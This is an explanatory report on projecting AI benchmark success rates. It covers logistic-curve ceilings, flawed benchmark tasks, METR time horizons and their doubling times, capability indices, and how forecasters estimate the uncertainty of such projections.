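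Pimpale and colleagues set the ceiling themselves instead of estimating it. They used 100% for every benchmark except RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which scores can exceed 1. For RE-Bench they used 1.67, the average of the highest scores that its creators thought achievable. Setting the ceiling this way is better than estimating it, provided that someone has checked the tasks.

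### Scores near 0% and 100%

Scores near the middle of the range are the most informative about the slope of a logistic curve. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, one extra success raises the log-odds by 0.04 when the score is 50%, but by 0.70 when the score is 1%, which is as much as a generation of progress in the example above. Near 100%, one extra failure can cancel an apparent generation of progress.

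Scores of exactly 0% are worse, because very different models can produce them. On a benchmark of 68 problems, a model that solves 1% of such problems on average has about an even chance of scoring zero, and a model that solves 0.1% scores zero 93% of the time. If both score zero, a forecaster can't tell them apart, even though they differ by 2.3 in log-odds, which is more than three generations of progress in the example.

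FrontierMath Erdős, with four success rates of zero and one of 3%, is in this position. Even the 3% is fragile, because extra attempts raised Astra's total from two solved problems to five. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Astra solved the original two in every attempt, six out of six and four out of four. It solved the other three in only some attempts, and each of those solutions cost more than the $300 limit. With a larger budget, a single run could therefore have solved anywhere from two to five problems. Going from two to five raises the log-odds of success by almost 1 without any change in the model.

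At the other end of the range, Astra scored 98% on the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath. The private part of that set has 41 problems, so Astra missed one. A later model can improve on this only by solving all 41, at which point the log-odds become infinite and the benchmark can no longer measure progress.

So the ideal data for estimating a slope are scores between perhaps 20% and 80%, but those scores are of little use for estimating the ceiling, as the three-generation example shows.

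### What puts a ceiling below 100%

*Flawed tasks* are the best-documented cause. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that an update to the FrontierMath benchmark on 12 June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. If no model could pass a faulty problem, the highest possible score before the update was about 57% on Tiers 1–3 and 62% on Tier 4. The real ceiling was probably a little higher, since a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* a month earlier reported fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Either way, the 60% ceiling in the invented example is close to the one that FrontierMath, a leading mathematics benchmark, had for more than a year.

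A forecaster who assumed a ceiling of 100% would have misread the trend. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports scores on Tiers 1–3 of 50.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 52.4% for its successor, GPT-5.5 Pro. With a ceiling of 100%, the gain is only 0.10 in log-odds, which looks like a stall. With a ceiling of 57%, the scores are 87% and 91% of the maximum, and the gain is 0.44, more than four times as large.

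The correction also changed the scores of unchanged models. OpenAI reported 35.4% for GPT-5.5 on the old Tier 4, while The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives about 75% on the new one. The old ceiling of 62% explains only part of that jump, because dividing 35.4% by 62% gives 57%. Differences in the test settings may explain some of the rest. Astra's later score of 98% showed that the ceiling came from the benchmark, not from a limit on AI.

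*Impossible tasks* also lower the ceiling. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 4,428 problems in Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics questions. They found 247 (5.6%) that a model could not solve from the information given, or that the grader could not properly check. One was to find the perimeter of a figure that was not included. GPT-5 correctly replied that it needed the picture, and the grader marked the reply wrong. If no model ever got credit for these problems, the ceiling would be about 94%. In practice, models get credit for a few of them. For example, GPT-5 gave the expected answer to a question that nobody could answer without seeing a particular competition's papers.

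*Unverifiable tasks* are those on which a model can succeed without getting credit. In Omni-MATH, 115 problems ask for a proof, but the grader checks only a short final answer. Ballon and colleagues also compared the benchmark's original AI grader with a newer one, GPT-5 mini, and had mathematicians examine 100 of their disagreements. Excluding cases where the problem itself was faulty, the original grader was wrong in 96.4% of these disagreements. On the hardest problems, switching graders changed one model's score by 12 points. A weak grader can therefore put a ceiling on scores that gets lower as the questions get harder, just when models are becoming able to answer them.

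Having to formalise a proof in Lean can also make success unattainable. When an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the written proof took 18 pages, but Epoch AI reports that the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines of code. The ceiling on FrontierMath Erdős therefore depends on the budget as well as the mathematics, and nobody knows how high it is.

The practical remedy is to find out why each unsolved task is unsolved. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) points out that when every model fails a task, the cause may be missing context, a broken environment, the scaffold or the checking program. It recommends publishing, for each hard task, whether a reference solution passes, whether an empty answer fails and whether the necessary tools are available. A forecaster can use these checks to set the curve's ceiling by counting the tasks that a correct solution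 would pass. Without these checks, it is better to run the projection with both the highest and lowest plausible ceilings than to choose one without saying so.

A forecaster can know roughly where the ceiling is and still misjudge when scores will reach it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified, the set of software tasks, made when the best score was 72%. Some forecasters put the saturation point near 90% and reasoned that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores enter the steep part of the S-curve. The median forecast for the end of the year was 88%, but the actual score was 81%.

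### The MIT FutureTech projection

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, 2026) contains one of the largest published projections made with a logistic curve. It covers general text-based tasks from across the labour market, such as management, sales and legal work, rather than research tasks, so only its method, not its numbers, is useful here.

The team started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in their jobs, and kept the tasks for which a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 wrote specific, self-contained examples of each task. The July 2026 version covers 6,648 tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation gave the models' answers 60,845 ratings from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them.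 An answer succeeds if it is rated 7 or higher, which means a manager would accept it as minimally sufficient without edits.

For the leading models of each period, the study fits this equation:

log-odds of success = 0.438 + 0.411 R − 0.308 log₁₀ T

*R* is the model's release date in years since January 2023, and *T* is the time a person needs for the task, in minutes. The term with *R* shifts the whole logistic curve upwards, multiplying the odds of success by e^0.411, or about 1.5, for each later year of release. The term with *T* lowers the odds for longer tasks, and the time a person needs can also serve as a scale of difficulty.

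For a 90-minute task, T is 90 and the last term is −0.602. For a model released in April 2024, R is 1.25 and the log-odds are 0.35, which gives a success rate of 59%. For a model released in July 2025, R is 2.5 and the log-odds are 0.86, which gives 70%. These rates match the study's headline finding, a rise from about 60% to about 70% in five quarters.

Mertens and colleagues also express the pace as a halving time. The failure rate (100% minus the success rate) halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on task length. They project that, if the trend continues, most of the tasks will reach success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030. For answers of superior quality (a rating of 9), the range is 78% to 91%.

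The halving time gives a simple check on the main projection. In July 2025, models failed about 30% of the 90-minute tasks. If the failure rate halves every 2.8 years, it would halve 1.6 times in the 4.5 years to the start of 2030 and fall to 9.8%. If it halves every 2.2 years, it would halve just over twice and fall to 7.3%. The success rate would then be 90% to 93%, which is within the published range.

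The upper end of the range comes from shorter tasks and the lower end from longer ones. In the second quarter of 2024, the fitted success rate was 67% for tasks of about six minutes and 44% for tasks of about five days. Over 5.75 years, the shorter halving time for the failure rate raises success on the short tasks to 95%, and the longer one raises success on the long tasks to 87%. Both results are slightly below the published ones because a logistic curve has no fixed halving time. The halving time equals ln 2 / (0.411 p), where p is the success rate, so it shortens from 2.8 years at a success rate of 61% towards 1.7 years near 100%. The published halving times are approximations from the middle of the data. The full equation gives success rates of 89% to 96% at the start of 2030, and the upper figure reaches 97% by the end of that year.

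The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes a ceiling of 100%. Nearly all the observed tasks had fitted success rates between 44% and 67% at the start of the period, a range that is good for estimating the slope but not the ceiling. If workers would reject 15% of answers however good they were, because they disagree about what a manager would accept, the ceiling would be 85%. A logistic curve with that ceiling can pass through the same 59% and 70% for the 90-minute tasks, but it gives 84% at the start of 2030 instead of 94%.

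The authors also tried a complementary log-log curve and got similar projections. That curve approaches 100% too, though at a different pace, so the check doesn't test for a lower ceiling. Collecting more ratings made the slope more certain, but it doesn't test for a lower ceiling either. The first version of the paper, in March 2026, used about 17,000 ratings and projected 80% to 95% by 2029. The July equation, based on more than three times as many ratings, gives 85% to 93% for the start of 2029.

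Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound because it assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace, and they see reasons for a slowdown. Developers have already increased computing by several orders of magnitude, and further increases may become too expensive. Improvements in algorithms may be slowing, and physical limits may limit hardware improvements. The projection is an upper bound only if progress doesn't speed up, and the newest models in the study date from August 2025, so it can't capture any acceleration since then.

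The MIT study's pace is not a guide to research tasks either. Success rates in the study rose by 0.41 log-odds per year, while the best scores on MLE-bench, the set of machine-learning competitions, rose by about 1.7 per year. At the study's rate, the best MLE-bench score would have risen from 17% in October 2024 to about 26% in February 2026, but it reached 64%. Part of the difference may be due to the tests, since the models in the study answered in at most 700 words and could not open files or use software, while the systems on MLE-bench write and run code.

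## Does a scale of task difficulty make the projection sounder?

A scale of task difficulty makes a projection sounder in one respect, because it lets a forecaster use results on both easy and hard tasks to estimate a single trend with no ceiling at 100%. But a forecaster who wants a success rate has to convert the trend back into a percentage, which again requires choosing a curve and accounting for the ceiling. The best-known scale is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability. The main alternative is a capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number.

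### How METR measures a time horizon

The original set, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, has 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster.

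METR first timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary mean would.

METR then ran each model about eight times on every task and recorded each run as a success or a failure. For tasks that produce a score, METR set a pass mark based on human performance. The pass mark for the machine-learning research tasks in RE-Bench is the average score people reached in about eight hours.

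Next, METR fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

log-odds of success = β (ln h − ln t)

Here *t* is the length of the task, and *h* and *β* are parameters fitted separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the log-odds are 0 and the success rate is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of one hour and a slope of 1 would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 33% of two-hour tasks.

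METR plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. No ordinary benchmark could measure both models, because GPT-2 would score zero on any benchmark hard enough to challenge o3.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long a model can work on its own. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

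### How quickly the horizon doubles

METR's first estimate, based on models from 2019 to early 2025, was a doubling every 207 days, or about seven months. The 2024 models alone gave 143 days. Most later estimates are shorter still. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year and 185 days for 2024. The difference between the two estimates for 2024, 143 and 185 days, shows how much the result depends on a handful of models.

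METR has since enlarged the task set. The doubling time was four months on the plot METR used until November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In that month's update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put it at 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

| Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year | Source |
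|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
| 2024 only | 143 days | 5.9 times | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times | ryan_greenblatt |
| Recent models, earlier plot | 4 months | 8 times | Newsroom America |
| Recent models, November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times | Kinniment and colleagues |

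These differences compound. Starting from a horizon of five hours, two years of growth at the seven-month pace leads to 54 hours, a little over a working week. At the 3.6-month pace it leads to about 510 hours, or three months of full-time work. (Whether the shorter doubling times reflect a lasting acceleration is a separate question.)

The doubling time also depends on the tasks. When METR applied the same method to SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software tasks, it got a doubling time of around 70 days. This may be because the human times are estimates for people who already know the code. Those estimates may be too short for outsiders, especially on the easier tasks, which would make the horizon appear to grow faster than it did.

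### Converting a horizon back into a success rate

An AI agent with a five-hour horizon succeeds on about 50% of five-hour tasks, but a laboratory may want to know when the rate will reach 99%. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate this. He assumed that a task is a long chain of small steps, that failing any step fails the task, and that the chance of failure is the same for each minute a person would need to do the work.

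If *q* is the chance of getting through one minute's worth of work, the chance of getting through L minutes is q multiplied by itself L times, or q^L. The 50% horizon H is the length at which q^H equals one half, which makes q equal to 2^(−1/H). Substituting this into q^L gives the success rate on a task of length L:

success rate = 2^(−L/H)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the horizon as the half-life. For a horizon of five hours, or 300 minutes, the chance of failure is about 0.23% per minute. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so a model with a 50% chance of completing a five-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a ten-hour one.

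Solving the formula for L gives the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, or about 1.6 hours for this model. The 99% horizon is 0.0145 times the 50% horizon, or about four minutes, so a model that completes half of all five-hour tasks would be highly reliable only on very short ones.

By the same formula, success on a five-hour task rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96% over four doublings of the horizon. At high success rates, each doubling roughly halves the failure rate, so reaching 99% takes about six doublings in all. That is three and a half years at the seven-month pace, or 22 months at the 3.6-month pace.

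### An alternative based on the hardest step

The model in Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* instead assumes that a task's hardest step decides the outcome. Longer tasks have more steps and are also more likely to include an especially hard one.

Suppose the task has *t* random numbers, one for each unit of its length, and the model has *h* numbers from the same distribution. The model succeeds if it has the largest number overall. Each of the *h* + *t* numbers is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance of success is *h*/(*h* + *t*). The odds of success are then *h*/*t*, as in the standard Bradley-Terry model of contests, where the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two sides' strengths. Taking logarithms gives METR's logistic curve with β equal to 1.

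Hilton could check the idea's prediction against METR's data. The fitted slopes for 14 AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, and most were a little below 1. Hilton points out that errors in the human times would lower the slope by flattening the curve.

The table compares the two models at a five-hour horizon. It also includes a logistic curve with a slope of 0.75, near the lower end of the fitted range.

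| | Ord's model | Logistic, slope 1 | Logistic, slope 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 97 minutes | 75 minutes | 47 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 4.4 minutes | 3.0 minutes | 39 seconds |
| Success on a five-hour task after one doubling | 71% | 67% | 63% |
| After two doublings | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| After four doublings | 96% | 94% | 89% |
| Doublings needed to reach 99% | 6.1 | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| Success now on a 40-hour task | 0.4% | 11% | 17% |

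Ord's model and Hilton's give similar answers for tasks shorter than the horizon, where the slope matters more than the choice between them. For tasks much longer than the horizon, they differ greatly. Under Ord's model, success on a 40-hour task starts at 0.4% and rises to 6%, 25% and 50% over three doublings of the horizon. Under Hilton's, it starts at 11% and rises to 20%, 33% and 50%. Many research projects are longer than the horizons METR has measured, so a forecast of when AI models will first complete them depends heavily on whether it uses Ord's model or Hilton's.

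### Which model fits better

METR's data do not settle the question. Ord plotted his curve over METR's results for six models and judged that it fitted some better than the logistic and others worse, but about as well overall. He counts it as an advantage that his curve needs one constant per model instead of two. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared an exponential decay with METR's logistic on mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves ranked the AI models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons.

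METR found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Hilton's model implies a ratio of four and Ord's implies 3.1, so METR's finding fits Hilton's model better. However, this finding doesn't independently test whether a logistic curve is right, because METR reads both horizons off a fitted logistic curve and the ratio depends only on the curve's slope.

As Hilton says, Ord's model also leaves out an AI's ability to recover from small errors, while Hilton's leaves out failures on steps other than the hardest. Ord replied that his model was a null hypothesis for others to beat, and that he expected this to happen eventually.

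METR's human data don't fit a constant failure rate. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took around an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, their success should have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. This may be because people are better at correcting their mistakes. The curve could also level off because it combines people of different ability, and the strongest keep succeeding on tasks that are too long for the others.

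The same thing can happen when tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 AI models. All of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if repeated runs were independent.

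A 50% success rate therefore reflects the mix of tasks more than the chance of success on any one task, and this affects how much a second attempt helps. If every task had a 50% chance, two independent attempts would raise the success rate to 75%. With METR's split into thirds, and a 50% chance on each task in the mixed group, two attempts raise it only to 58%.

Ord's explanation also uses comparisons between different tasks to describe what happens within one, treating the first hour of a ten-hour task as if it were a one-hour task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes that whether tasks of different lengths have comparable beginnings is an empirical question. If they don't, Ord's formula can still be a useful approximation, but it would not show that agents fail at a constant rate as they work.

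The logistic curve is the better default for most projections because its slope can be estimated from the data instead of following from an assumption about steps. The 99% horizons are not very reliable under either model. METR doesn't publish them because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### What the time horizon adds

If the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly over time, METR's formula makes the log-odds of success on tasks of any fixed length rise linearly too. Converting the horizon back to a success rate therefore gives an ordinary logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. The forecaster gains a slope estimated from tasks of all lengths, including long ones on which success is still rare.

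Each doubling of the horizon should add β × ln 2 to the log-odds of success. With a doubling time of four months and a slope between 0.75 and 1, the log-odds should rise by 0.13 to 0.17 per month. The best score on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, rose by 0.14 per month, which is within that range. The leading scores on Terminal-Bench-Science rose by 0.9 per month in the summer of 2026, at least five times as fast as the formula predicts. The tasks in that benchmark were chosen to be ones that the models of the day mostly failed, so the time horizon may still be a fair guide to general progress despite this miss.

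Forecasters still have to check the tasks to estimate the maximum success rate, because even a model with a time horizon of a thousand years would fail a task with a wrong answer key.

The scale also has a practical upper limit. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. A task set for measuring horizons saturates like any other, and METR needs longer tasks to extend the scale.

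### The capability index

A capability index avoids human times altogether. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates one from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Few of the models took all the same tests. But if models A and B share one benchmark and B and C share another, the results for B make it possible to compare A with C. The index links all the models in this way, using the formula:

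score = σ(α (C − D))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. As in earlier formulas, σ converts log-odds into a rate, so a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The slope *α* is high when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because a small improvement then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would give the same predictions, so the paper fixes the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

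The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units per year. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 3.2 and a slope of 3, GPT-5's capability would be 0.55 units below the benchmark's difficulty, which gives log-odds of −1.65 and a score of 16%. At that rate, the leading model a year later would score 50%, and the one a year after that 84%. The projected scores again follow a logistic curve over time, with a ceiling of 100%.

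The paper's three-year forecast extends the same line. Adding 1.65 units to GPT-5's score gives 4.3, and the paper rounds its own projection for October 2028 to about 4.4. To make this easier to interpret, it converts capability into a time horizon in minutes:

time horizon = e^(3.69 C − 4.58)

For o3, the formula converts a capability of 2.51 into a horizon of 108 minutes, close to METR's 110. For 2028, the paper forecasts a horizon of 17 weeks. A capability of 4.4 gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks if every hour of the week counts, and reaching 17 weeks takes a capability of 4.5. People work about 40 hours a week, so 1,900 hours is closer to a working year. Adding 0.1 to the capability lengthens the horizon by about 45%, and subtracting 0.1 shortens it by about 31%, so even a small rounding difference matters in a forecast this far ahead.

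The conversion is also based on models with horizons of up to a few hours, and the forecast applies it to a horizon several hundred times longer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80% success, horizons converted from such an index are 33 to 41 times those OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work.

Reducing a model to one number loses information about its strengths. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. An index that rose mostly because of coding could therefore mislead a forecaster interested in mathematics.

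New and difficult benchmarks cause another problem, because most scores on them are close to zero. The paper warns that its difficulty estimates for the newest ones are probably too high. A projection based on those estimates would be too pessimistic about research tasks that models cannot yet do.

### Are equal steps on the scale equally difficult?

Extending a straight line on METR's plot treats every doubling of task length as an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's enlarged set of 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI based on which models completed it, and used a spline, a flexible curve, to compare that difficulty with the time humans take.

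The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute ones. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This substantially changes the horizons of some older models but affects the overall trend less. The largest corrections are for GPT-4-era models, with horizons of two to 15 minutes, while the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated an ability score for each model without using the flat curve to convert it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's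 horizons may therefore measure ability well even where their values in minutes are inaccurate.

The objection is more serious for projections than for the past. METR's tasks go up to about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty increases with task length beyond that. If month-long tasks are barely more difficult for AI than week-long ones, the horizon could jump from a week to a month with little improvement in the models. If they are much more difficult, the horizon could stall even as the models keep improving at the same pace.

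Gregory Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units. Someone who gets six questions right on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but not 50% better. A test can put people or models in order without showing how far apart they are.

Time horizons illustrate the problem. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 about 12. If every hour of horizon represented the same amount of capability, the seven-hour gain between these models would exceed all earlier AI progress. The logarithm of the horizon gives a more sensible picture, but its units may not represent equal amounts of capability either.

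Lewis thinks the capability index has the same weakness. The formula assumes that going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark takes the same improvement as going from 50% to 73%. This assumption comes from the logistic curve, and other curves can fit the scores just as well. He concedes that a different curve would change the broad picture little. Even the models' ranks, which discard the distances between models, have a correlation of about 0.97 with the index.

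Lewis is more worried about how people choose benchmarks. Test designers aim for tasks that current and upcoming models can almost do, as with Terminal-Bench's science tasks. If progress slowed but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of difficulty, scores could keep rising as fast as before. The index can detect this only if every benchmark follows the same type of curve, which he doubts.

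His argument is convincing against claims such as "AI is twice as capable as last year", but projecting a success rate requires only a scale that predicts success on the tasks in question and a past trend on that scale that was regular enough to extend. A forecaster can check both without knowing what a unit of capability is.

The choice of scale still affects the forecast. Adding another seven hours to Opus 4.6's horizon gives 19 hours for the next model, while multiplying by the same factor again gives 29. The reason for multiplying is that exponential growth fitted far better than a straight line in hours when METR compared the two on models from 2019 to March 2025. If that pattern ends, the scale gives no reason to expect it to return.

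### Human times that nobody measured

Some of the human times behind METR's scale are estimates. In the original study, researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks. In the enlarged set, METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks, usually because too few people had completed them. The share is much higher for tasks of eight hours or more, which matter most for the newest models. METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of the 31.

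A task's measured time also depends on who does it. On a small set of real changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The same task might count as one hour or ten depending on which group sets the standard, so a five-hour horizon is best understood as five hours for a skilled newcomer.

Errors of this kind affect the horizon much more than its doubling time. If every recorded time were twice the true one, every horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timings were systematically wrong by as much as individual people's times differ. Counting the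 attempts on which people failed raised the horizons by 28–47%.

An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time too. Suppose METR records one-minute tasks correctly but 1,000-minute tasks at twice their true length. A recorded rise in the horizon from one minute to 1,000 would look like ten doublings when only nine had happened, so a reported doubling time of seven months should be 7.8. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and the trend slower than it is. The public data cannot rule this out.

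Unsolved research problems have no human completion time to measure. *BRIDGE* (2026) partly solves this problem for other tasks without timings. It estimates their difficulty from which models complete them, then converts difficulty into human time using METR's tasks as a reference. It has been applied to MLE-bench, among others. But when every model fails a problem, the results set only a minimum for its difficulty. Every model failed 66 of the 68 conjectures in the main run of FrontierMath Erdős, so neither a time horizon nor a capability index can yet give a reliable date for solving them.

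## How is the uncertainty of a projection estimated?

Forecasters usually estimate the uncertainty of a projection by calculating how much it would change if they had tested the models on different tasks. The resulting error bar does not account for the possibility that they chose the wrong curve or that progress will not continue as before. For a projection several generations ahead, those two possibilities can matter more than everything the error bar covers.

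### Four layers of uncertainty

*Sampling error* arises because a model attempts a limited number of tasks. A model that succeeds on 50 of 100 tasks could easily succeed on 45 or 55 of another 100 of the same kind.

*Slope error* is uncertainty about the average pace of improvement, and it comes from sampling error and uneven progress. On Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, the gains from one Anthropic model to the next ranged from 0.44 to 0.96 log-odds across five models. Adding the smallest gain to Opus 5.5's score gives a projected score of 73% for the next model, and adding the largest gives 82%.

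*Curve uncertainty* is uncertainty about which type of curve the trend follows, including where its ceiling lies.

*Process change* is the possibility that the causes of past gains will speed up, weaken or stop. Past scores are a poor guide to such a change because they all come from before it.

Published error bars usually cover sampling error and slope error but leave out future changes in the trend and differences between the test tasks and real work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, for instance, projects that AI will reach a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The paper warns that this interval excludes both of those sources, which account for most of its authors' uncertainty. Fitting the trend only to models from 2024 and 2025 puts half the probability in late 2026 or 2027, before the original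 interval begins.

The paper also shows why slope error matters for distant forecasts. If AI starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and the doubling time is 218 days, it would reach a one-month horizon in 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, it would get there 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long instead, it would get there 4.8 years later.

### Intervals for the three-generation example

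In the earlier example, three generations scored 20%, 35% and 50%. Suppose each model attempted 100 independent tasks. The standard error of a score's log-odds, a measure of its typical sampling error, is:

standard error = √(1 / (n p (1 − p)))

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *p* the success rate. The standard errors are 0.25, 0.21 and 0.20.

The slope is half the difference between the last log-odds and the first, so its standard error is half of √(0.25² + 0.20²), or 0.16. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which puts the slope between 0.38 and 1.01. The odds of success could therefore be growing by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7 per generation.

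The projection for generation 4 is the average log-odds plus two slopes. Written in terms of the three scores' log-odds, *L*₁, *L*₂ and *L*₃, that is:

projection = −⅔ L₁ + ⅓ L₂ + 4⁄3 L₃ = 0.72

To get its standard error, the forecaster squares each weight, multiplies it by the square of that score's standard error, adds the results and takes the square root:

√(4⁄9 × 0.0625 + 1⁄9 × 0.0440 + 16⁄9 × 0.0400) = 0.32

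The interval is 0.72 ± 0.63 in log-odds, which is a success rate of 52% to 79%. For generation 8, the weights are −8⁄3, ⅓ and 10⁄3, and the same calculation gives a standard error of 0.95.

| | Generation 4 | Generation 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Projected log-odds | 0.72 | 3.49 |
| Standard error | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 95% interval, log-odds | 0.09 to 1.35 | 1.64 to 5.34 |
| 95% interval, success rate | 52% to 79% | 84% to 99.5% |
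| Forecast of the curve with a 60% ceiling | 56% | 60% |

The interval for generation 8 is narrower in percentage points, although the standard error on the log-odds scale has tripled. Near 100%, a large difference in log-odds is only a small difference in percentage points, so a distant forecast can look more certain than a near one.

The curve with a 60% ceiling fits the three scores about equally well, but its forecast for generation 8 is far outside the interval. The interval gives the likely error only if success rates follow a logistic curve towards 100%. If the ceiling is actually 60%, the next model's score might not reveal the mistake, because 56% is inside the interval for generation 4.

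Testing on more tasks can make the interval more misleading. If each model had attempted 1,000 tasks and kept the same success rate, the interval for generation 8 would shrink to 95–98%, but both curves would still fit about equally well.

These intervals are for the model's underlying success rate. A forecast of generation 4's score on 100 new tasks must also include that test's sampling error, which widens the interval to 49–81%.

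The calculation also depends on the tasks being independent. Suppose the 100 tasks were 20 groups of five tasks so similar that a model always passed or failed all five. Each score would then contain only as much information as a score on 20 independent tasks, and the interval for generation 4 would widen to 33–89%.

### METR's bootstrap

METR's tasks do come in groups. The enlarged set has about 80 families, each with between one and 20 similar tasks, such as making crosswords of different sizes. METR estimates the uncertainty with a *bootstrap*, a method that repeatedly resamples the existing data to imitate running the study again. For each model, it works like this:

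1. Draw families at random, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Within each of those families, draw tasks in the same way.
3. For each of those tasks, draw from the model's recorded attempts in the same way.
4. Fit the logistic curve to the resampled results and record the time horizon.

After thousands of repetitions, METR drops the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of the horizons, and the range of the rest is the 95% interval. Drawing whole families first prevents a large family of near-identical tasks from counting as many independent pieces of evidence.

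The intervals are wide. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR later enlarged the task set, increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. According to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this lowered the upper end of the interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

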